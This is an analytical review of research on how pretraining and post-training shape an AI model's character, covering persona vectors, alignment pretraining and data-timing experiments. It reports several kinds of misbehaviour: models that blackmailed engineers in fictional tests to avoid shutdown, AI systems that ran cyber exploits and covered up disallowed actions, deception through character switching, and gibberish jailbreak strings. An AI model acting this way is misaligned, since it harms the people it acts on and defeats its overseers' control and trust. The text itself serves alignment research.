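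Such a story is easy to tell after the fact. If the careless programmer also added vulnerabilities 80% of the time, three examples would leave that character with a probability of 91% and the saboteur with 9%. The same theory would then have predicted a sloppy model instead of a malicious one, and the internet has many careless programmers. One reply is that even careless people write safe code some of the time, whereas all 6,000 training answers were insecure. Even if the careless programmer wrote insecure code 79% of the time and the saboteur 80%, 6,000 insecure answers would favour the saboteur by a factor of more than 10³².

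But if the evidence is that overwhelming, the model should play the saboteur almost all the time, and even the 14-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers in at most 40% of cases. A saboteur might hide its intentions, but it seems more likely that fine-tuning only loosely resembles updating on evidence. Marks and colleagues also think the strict version is probably too strong.

In another of their examples, a model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, and stated that the United States has 38 states. Few modern writers use those names, so it is natural to infer that the author lived in that period. *Story Imprinting* (2026) later tested the idea more directly by fine-tuning a model only on third-person stories about human characters. The stories contained nothing directly about the Assistant, but it still took on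 traits from characters it resembled.

These results partly support and partly weaken the claim that pretraining determines what a model is like. The toxic and sarcastic characters come from pretraining, and fine-tuning uses them. But a few thousand examples, or a tiny adapter, are enough to turn a helpful assistant into one that recommends robbing banks. Post-training can therefore change a model's character drastically while reusing nearly everything the model learned in pretraining.

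### Human habits and inhuman mistakes

Marks and colleagues also draw on how assistants talk. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, the standard example of a misaligned goal in writing about AI. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips.

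The paperclip example shows that ideas about AI in pretraining text affect how a model portrays itself. The other examples are weaker evidence, because people commonly write "our ancestors" when discussing evolution. A model could copy the phrase without representing the Assistant as a human character.

Some model behaviour is unlike that of any human character, and Marks and colleagues discuss it as "complicating evidence". Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8 was correct, told the user it was incorrect, then apologised and reversed itself. Researchers can also find near-gibberish strings that make a model comply with harmful requests, though they wouldn't persuade any ordinary character.

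They answer that a story's author can make mistakes that the character wouldn't. A chemist in a novel might say that water boils at 50°C because the author doesn't know better. The gibberish strings similarly corrupt the model's portrayal of the Assistant. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as evidence for it while inhuman behaviour can be put down to a flawed portrayal. The theory would be easier to test if it predicted which flaws to expect.

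### The Assistant's place among the characters

Measurements inside models give firmer support. Marks and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues found a direction in activation space, called the Assistant Axis. The Assistant lies at one end, near helpful human professionals. Pushing a model's activations toward the other end made it seem to stop identifying as an AI, and emotional conversations could shift them the same way without this intervention. The axis also exists in base models, where it seems to represent human characters who behave like assistants.

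Lindsey co-wrote both the persona selection paper and an earlier study of persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as evil or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Since Anthropic staff wrote much of this literature, tests by other groups are especially useful. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), by Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL, examines when such directions form, using 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. It covers four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

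A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions to play a part, so the researchers described a character called Alex, for example as someone who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue the description. They subtracted the average activations for the opposite character to get a direction v. To steer a model, they added this direction to its activations h at one layer:

h ← h + c μ v / |v|

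Here μ is the typical length of the activations at that layer, so c is the size of the push as a fraction of μ. This makes pushes comparable between checkpoints whose activations differ in length.

Usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining (roughly 13 billion tokens). They may have existed earlier, when the model could not yet write well enough for the method to detect them. Humour took much longer and had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Directions from early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume".

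That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the results. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining. That was enough for them to steer the model, but it means pretraining changed the directions a great deal. The experiment also shows only that the finished assistant responds when someone adds these directions, not how much its ordinary behaviour depends on them.

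Post-training didn't affect the four traits equally. SFT reduced the effect of steering only for impoliteness, and the effects for evil and sycophancy fell only with DPO. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) finds that post-training also unevenly changes how strongly a persona's attributes influence a model's answers. In Olmo 3, SFT strengthened this influence in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened it for gender in all three tasks.

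Emotion concepts also appear before post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes detected emotional content equally well in base models and their assistant versions, although alignment training had rearranged the geometry of the representations, and presents this as support for the persona selection model. The result suggests that the information comes from pretraining, but Laubrock's experiments showed that how a model uses what it represents can change greatly even when probes remain equally accurate.

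If the Assistant is a character from pretraining, the base model should already contain much of what is needed to understand it. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) tests this by asking base models about assistants' behaviour. In one case, an assistant was secretly instructed to convey its love of owls while writing only sequences of numbers. As the title indicates, base models detected some hidden intentions that models prompted to act as classifiers missed.

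Inheriting a character from pretraining also has a disadvantage. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out that post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, so the Assistant may end up with a patchwork of values that nobody chose.

### Is there anything behind the character?

Marks and colleagues leave open how completely the Assistant's character explains an AI system's behavior. One extreme view, called the shoggoth after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, is that the language model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant only as a mask, which it could one day take off. The opposite view is that the model is a neutral simulator, which runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program. Any goals then belong to the character, so a developer who gets the character right has solved most of the alignment problem.

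Post-training might create a router, a simple mechanism that chooses between characters. Suppose that a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer then trains the model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice as a liar, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives the user although neither character lies, so an auditor who searches the model for signs of a lying character might find nothing.

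Outside conversations, assistants often behave like base models. When given "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. This counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view, in which an agent with its own goals lies behind the assistant, because such an agent would presumably pursue its goals in any format.

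However, the simulator isn't entirely neutral. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user flips a coin to choose the task, with heads for a probability puzzle and tails for a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result. The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%, even though it was predicting the user's words, not the Assistant's. Across many such pairs of tasks, its base model usually gave heads and tails about equal probability.

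*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) repeated the test on open models with 100 pairs of tasks, each in four arrangements to cancel out any preference for the word "heads" or for the task that comes first. Base models were close to neutral, while the assistant versions mostly favoured the harmless task, and larger models did so more strongly. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 assistant gave the harmless task a probability of about 83%. Within each of six models, the harmful tasks that the assistant was most averse to also tended to shift the coin's odds most.

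The preference appeared at the DPO stage in the Instruct version of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 model, but it did not appear at any stage in the Olmo 3 Think model. The Instruct version's DPO data compare chat answers, while the Think model's DPO data compare strong and weak reasoning. The behavior rewarded by the preference data therefore seems to matter more than the training method.

Nguyen also tested assistants that other researchers had misaligned by fine-tuning them on bad advice. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which had favoured the harmless task only slightly, training on bad sports or financial advice made the harmful task more likely than the harmless one. The Qwen models still favoured the harmless task, but less strongly. None of this training involved coins or predicting what users write.

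Nguyen offers two explanations for the bias, and the experiments don't distinguish between them. The Assistant's traits may affect how the model portrays other speakers, or post-training may have given the whole predictor preferences of its own. Either way, post-training did more than choose a character for the Assistant's turns. Training other models to play different characters and repeating the coin test would show whether the bias changes with the character.

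The balance may also shift as developers use more reinforcement learning. Networks that learned Go from scratch pursued goals without any human characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues expect that as post-training grows, the argument that it only brings out existing abilities will weaken. They saw no sign during 2025 that their account had become a worse guide to behaviour, but they are uncertain about the future.

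### Why good behaviour spreads less easily

Training a model on a few thousand examples of good conduct often fails to make it reliably good, even though a few thousand examples of bad code can make it malicious. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

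In some tests, models blackmailed engineers in fictional stories to avoid being shut down. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, training models on similar scenarios stopped the blackmail in the test but didn't reduce misalignment in separate audits. The problem also appears outside Anthropic. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of midtraining on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after reasoning training.

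The persona selection model can account for this difference. An honest character would refuse to blackmail the engineer, but so would one that behaves well only when it recognises a test. If both refuse 99% of the time, a thousand examples of refusal do nothing to distinguish them. An unrequested vulnerability is much more informative, because few well-meaning characters would add one. The same reasoning fits the finding that a little correct health advice could restore a misaligned model, since a malicious character would be unlikely to give it.

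On this account, developers need examples that a merely compliant character would be unlikely to produce. Explaining why an action is right may help more than further demonstrations. The same review of the blackmail research reports that teaching models reasons carried over better to new situations. But a character that only pretends to be good could also learn to give the right reasons, so the benefit may shrink as models get better at recognising what their trainers want.

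## What happens when the pretraining data are changed

If pretraining determines how an assistant tends to behave, developers should be able to change the assistant by changing the pretraining text. Researchers have tried adding text, removing it and labelling it. Most of their experiments vary both how much of the new text a model sees and when it sees it, so it is hard to tell whether an effect comes from the amount of text or from its use during pretraining.

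### Labelling text as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, training models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. In their most successful method, a classifier scored every sentence, and the researchers put a marker before each one to show whether its score was good or bad. The model still learned from offensive text, but it also learned which marker such text follows. When prompted with the "good" marker, it produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Removing the bad documents also made models better behaved, but it reduced their ability more than the markers did on two of the three tasks.

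Labelling all the text worked better than adding labels late. On a measure of leaked personal information, where lower is better, models scored 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels in the last half and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth. But a model that gets labels only in the last tenth also sees a tenth as many, and Korbak and colleagues link alignment to the quantity of feedback, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

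### Adding text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether models come to behave like the AI systems described in their training data. They compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each with 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. The first was trained on ordinary data. For the second, a keyword filter removed most text about AI, discarding about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's, and the documents explained why it had rejected the alternative.

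The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions but not in the other 1,503. All four versions then went through the same SFT and DPO. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

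| Training data | Base, covered scenarios | Base, other scenarios | After post-training, covered | After post-training, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Badly behaved AI added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to scenarios that the documents didn't cover. Post-training reduced the gap between the model trained on these documents and the ordinary one from 35.5 points to 21.7. This fits the persona selection model, according to which text about AI changes what kind of character the Assistant is likely to be.

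The ordinary base model's baseline score of 44.7% is not far below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. It was also the version most inclined to pick an option because of its position in the list. Its score may therefore be due more to confusion than to bad behavior learned from science fiction.

Stronger models also do well on this test without the added documents. After post-training, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models made misaligned choices on 17.3% and 15.2% of the covered scenarios, close to the 13.2% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Both were pretrained on far more text and had more extensive post-training than that model. The added documents may therefore have given a weak model a benefit that stronger models get by other means, and it isn't clear how much they would help a frontier model.

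Ability fell modestly when training included the documents about well-behaved AI throughout, with the average score across seven benchmarks dropping from 49% to 45%. Most of the loss came from two reasoning tests, where scores fell from 85% to 74% and from 66% to 55%. Tice and colleagues did only one training run per condition, so some of the drop may be ordinary variation between runs.

### Early or late

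The researchers also tried adding the documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training after it. These are the percentages of misaligned choices on the covered scenarios:

| When the documents appeared | Synthetic tokens | Well-behaved AI: base | Well-behaved AI: after post-training | Badly behaved AI: base | Badly behaved AI: after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
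| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2 | 13.2 | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Midtraining only | 500 million | 6.0 | 24.2 | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Final billion tokens | 500 million | 0.9 | 15.2 | 73.5 | 45.7 |

In base models, documents had a stronger effect when they were added later in pretraining, whether they showed good or bad behaviour. The 73.5% rate of misaligned choices is well above chance, so documents showing bad behaviour can push a model towards such choices. After post-training, the rate was lowest in the model that saw documents showing good behaviour at every stage of pretraining. However, that model was trained on 11 times as much synthetic text as the one that saw them only near the end, and its rate was only two percentage points lower.

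The comparison between the midtraining and last-minute versions is fairer because both used the same synthetic data, and the last-minute version scored nine points better. It doesn't isolate the effect of timing either, because the synthetic documents made up half of the final billion tokens but only about 1% of midtraining.

Surprisingly, including documents about badly behaved AI throughout training left the finished assistant better behaved than the ordinary one (a misalignment rate of 26.9%, compared with 34.9%), whereas adding them only late in training made it worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. That could be right, but they also saw this model's misalignment drop sharply at the start of midtraining, while it was still being trained on documents about misaligned AI, and they have no clear explanation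 for the drop.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, kept the data sources the same and varied when they introduced the safety data. They trained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, using text that a classifier had rated safe. After 0%, 20% or 60% of training, they added harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, along with examples of refusals. One version never received these additions and was the least safe base model, perhaps because it had no text about harm from which to learn to recognise harmful requests.

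With ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those whose pretraining data changed 20% or 60% of the way through training. After harmless fine-tuning on maths, changing the data at about 20% gave the best results. In another set-up, the harmful material also contained a warning marker, and a search procedure dropped any continuation after which the model predicted that marker. Changing the data from the beginning worked best there. The timing also affected the models' representations, as linear probes separated safe from harmful text more cleanly when the change came earlier.

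Models given safety data from an earlier point in pretraining saw more of it, but the safest model was often not the one that saw the most, so quantity can't fully explain the results. Every model given safety data kept receiving it until pretraining ended, so the experiment can't show whether text seen early in pretraining has a lasting effect by itself.

### What further training undoes

Harmless fine-tuning did not remove the effects that Tice and colleagues found. They trained the post-trained assistants on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the rates of misaligned choices stayed roughly the same. Elasticity predicts a drift back towards the base model, but they saw no sign of one.

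All four versions became broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and no choice of pretraining data consistently protected against this. Training on billions of tokens about well-behaved AI had changed what the model did by default, but had not made that default hard to overturn.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models lacked that knowledge, with no observed damage to their other abilities. The knowledge was also harder to restore, as these models withstood over ten times as much further training on the subject as models with existing post-training safeguards. They could still use such information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so filtering can't be the only defence.

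The contrast fits the earlier point that a few bits may be enough to switch a model from refusing to complying, while teaching it a body of facts takes many more. Filtering is therefore good evidence that pretraining supplies knowledge that post-training can't easily replace, but much weaker evidence that dispositions are equally hard to change.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Another approach leaves pretraining unchanged and tests which part of training a trait depends on. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this for 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. They asked models each question with and without the element that triggers the bias, and scored the difference from −1 to 1.

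They took two base models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, and trained each on its own instruction dataset and on the other's. With three random seeds for each combination, this gave 12 models, each with a list of 32 scores. They then asked whether the lists were more alike among models with the same base or among models with the same instruction data. One of their measures, the silhouette score, is

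(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a model's average distance from models with the same label and b its average distance from the others. The score was 0.104 when they grouped models by base model, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. So models were about 10% closer to those with the same base than to the rest, but only about 3% closer to those with the same instruction data.

The base model clearly mattered more than the instruction data, but the models did not group tightly by either one. When the researchers compared answers scenario by scenario instead of averaging them for each bias, the instruction data also had a statistically significant effect.

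Both base models scored close to zero on a test of whether prior beliefs distort judgements about valid arguments. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the instruction data were swapped, most of the models still scored in the direction associated with their base model. Fine-tuning seems to have brought out a tendency that the base models hardly showed, and the base model mostly determined its direction.

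It's harder to say which feature of the base model was responsible. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining text. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully fine-tuned. Those two models have much more similar designs, so architecture is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Pretraining one design on two bodies of text would isolate the effect of the data, but Itzhak and colleagues did not do this because of the cost. In the main experiment, they also trained small adapters instead of all the weights, which may have limited how much fine-tuning could change a model.

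### Documents after pretraining

Developers can also give a model pretraining-style documents after pretraining. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, did this to find out why Claude models had blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. They suspected that the safety training, mostly ordinary chats, had not covered situations where the model uses tools on its own, so the model relied on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

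Researchers trained a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act) and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. They then trained it to chat using a small set of ordinary conversations. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The rate was still falling as the collection of documents grew to about 350 million tokens.

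Tice and colleagues got much less benefit from stories. They added public-domain novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion, but these worked far worse than documents about the high-stakes scenarios themselves. They suggest that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be too small to generalise from a kind AI character in a novel to a decision about its own shutdown. Claude models are presumably better at this, but the stories also differed, as Anthropic's described the AI's reasons and inner state.

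Conversations could be just as effective as documents. Anthropic also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of conversations and averaged its rate of misbehaviour over three tests:

| Conversations | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| AI in a similar dilemma declines to misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
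| The same, in a larger set | 85 million | About 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data looked least like the tests and needed the fewest tokens. Its quality mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, and 1% with it. These results make it hard to argue that good values can enter a model only through pretraining, or only through documents.

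Kutasov and colleagues compared the two formats more directly by turning each document into a conversation with similar content. The documents were clearly better at teaching the model what the constitution contains and at preventing it from making things up. On open-ended questions about values, the two formats performed about equally well. The team says it doesn't fully understand the effect, but guesses that a model gets used to learning facts from documents during pretraining, while chats mainly teach it how to use those facts. If so, documents are effective because of pretraining, even when a developer adds them afterwards.

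The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model. But that training was for harmlessness, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. In OpenAI's experiments, reasoning training tended to erase the effects of midtraining, so it would be a harder test. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning.

### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, studied concern for animals because ordinary alignment training mostly ignores it and so would interfere less with the results. They trained one copy of the assistant version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 2,500 documents that link AI assistants with concern for animals, and another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both copies on ordinary instructions and tested them with 26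 questions about animal welfare, using another language model to grade the answers.

| Ordinary training examples afterwards | After documents | After questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The model trained on documents initially led by 36 points, but training on 5,000 ordinary examples eliminated that lead. The paper lists effects that "survive subsequent conventional fine-tuning" among its contributions, but its abstract reports that the advantage disappears, and the table supports the abstract. The question-and-answer model's compassion score also rose with ordinary training, which suggests that the test partly measures skill at answering questions.

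Even the initial lead is hard to interpret, because the documents contained 5.12 million tokens for the model to learn from, about 27 times as many as the 0.19 million in the answers. Documents might have no advantage over the same quantity of conversation.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh's effect faded, while the one in *Alignment Pretraining* didn't. They think this is because they trained an existing assistant and not a base model. But in another of their experiments they started from the base version of Llama, and ordinary SFT still greatly reduced compassion. The amount of text may matter more, since even the last-minute version in *Alignment Pretraining* had about 100 times as many synthetic tokens as theirs.

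### Stage, format or breadth

These experiments show that documents can change an assistant's dispositions and that the change sometimes survives post-training, but not that the documents have to be part of pretraining. Three explanations fit most of the results. A model may be easier to influence before it becomes an assistant. Documents may teach better than conversations at any stage. Or the format may hardly matter, and documents may work because they cover many situations and give reasons, which ordinary safety conversations often don't. Anthropic's results with advice data support the last explanation, since a small set of thoughtful conversations worked so well.

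To separate them, researchers could write a set of documents and turn it into conversations with the same content, range of situations and number of tokens to learn from. They would train one copy of a base model and one copy of a finished assistant on each set, then put all four models through the same post-training, which the assistants would be repeating. All four would have identical training after the new material, so recency couldn't explain a difference between them.

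If the pretraining stage matters, the effects of training on either format should last longer in the models that started as base models. If the document format matters, the effects of documents should last longer than those of conversations from either starting point. If all four models end up alike, content is the likely cause, which the researchers could check by repeating the experiment with material about a single kind of dilemma.

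A fifth model could get the documents early in pretraining and none later. It would then train on hundreds of billions of tokens of other text, so a weak result would be ambiguous, but a strong one would be the best evidence yet that early text has a lasting effect. Only this model would need a new full training run, which Tice and colleagues put at about $35,000. The first four could all branch from one existing base model.
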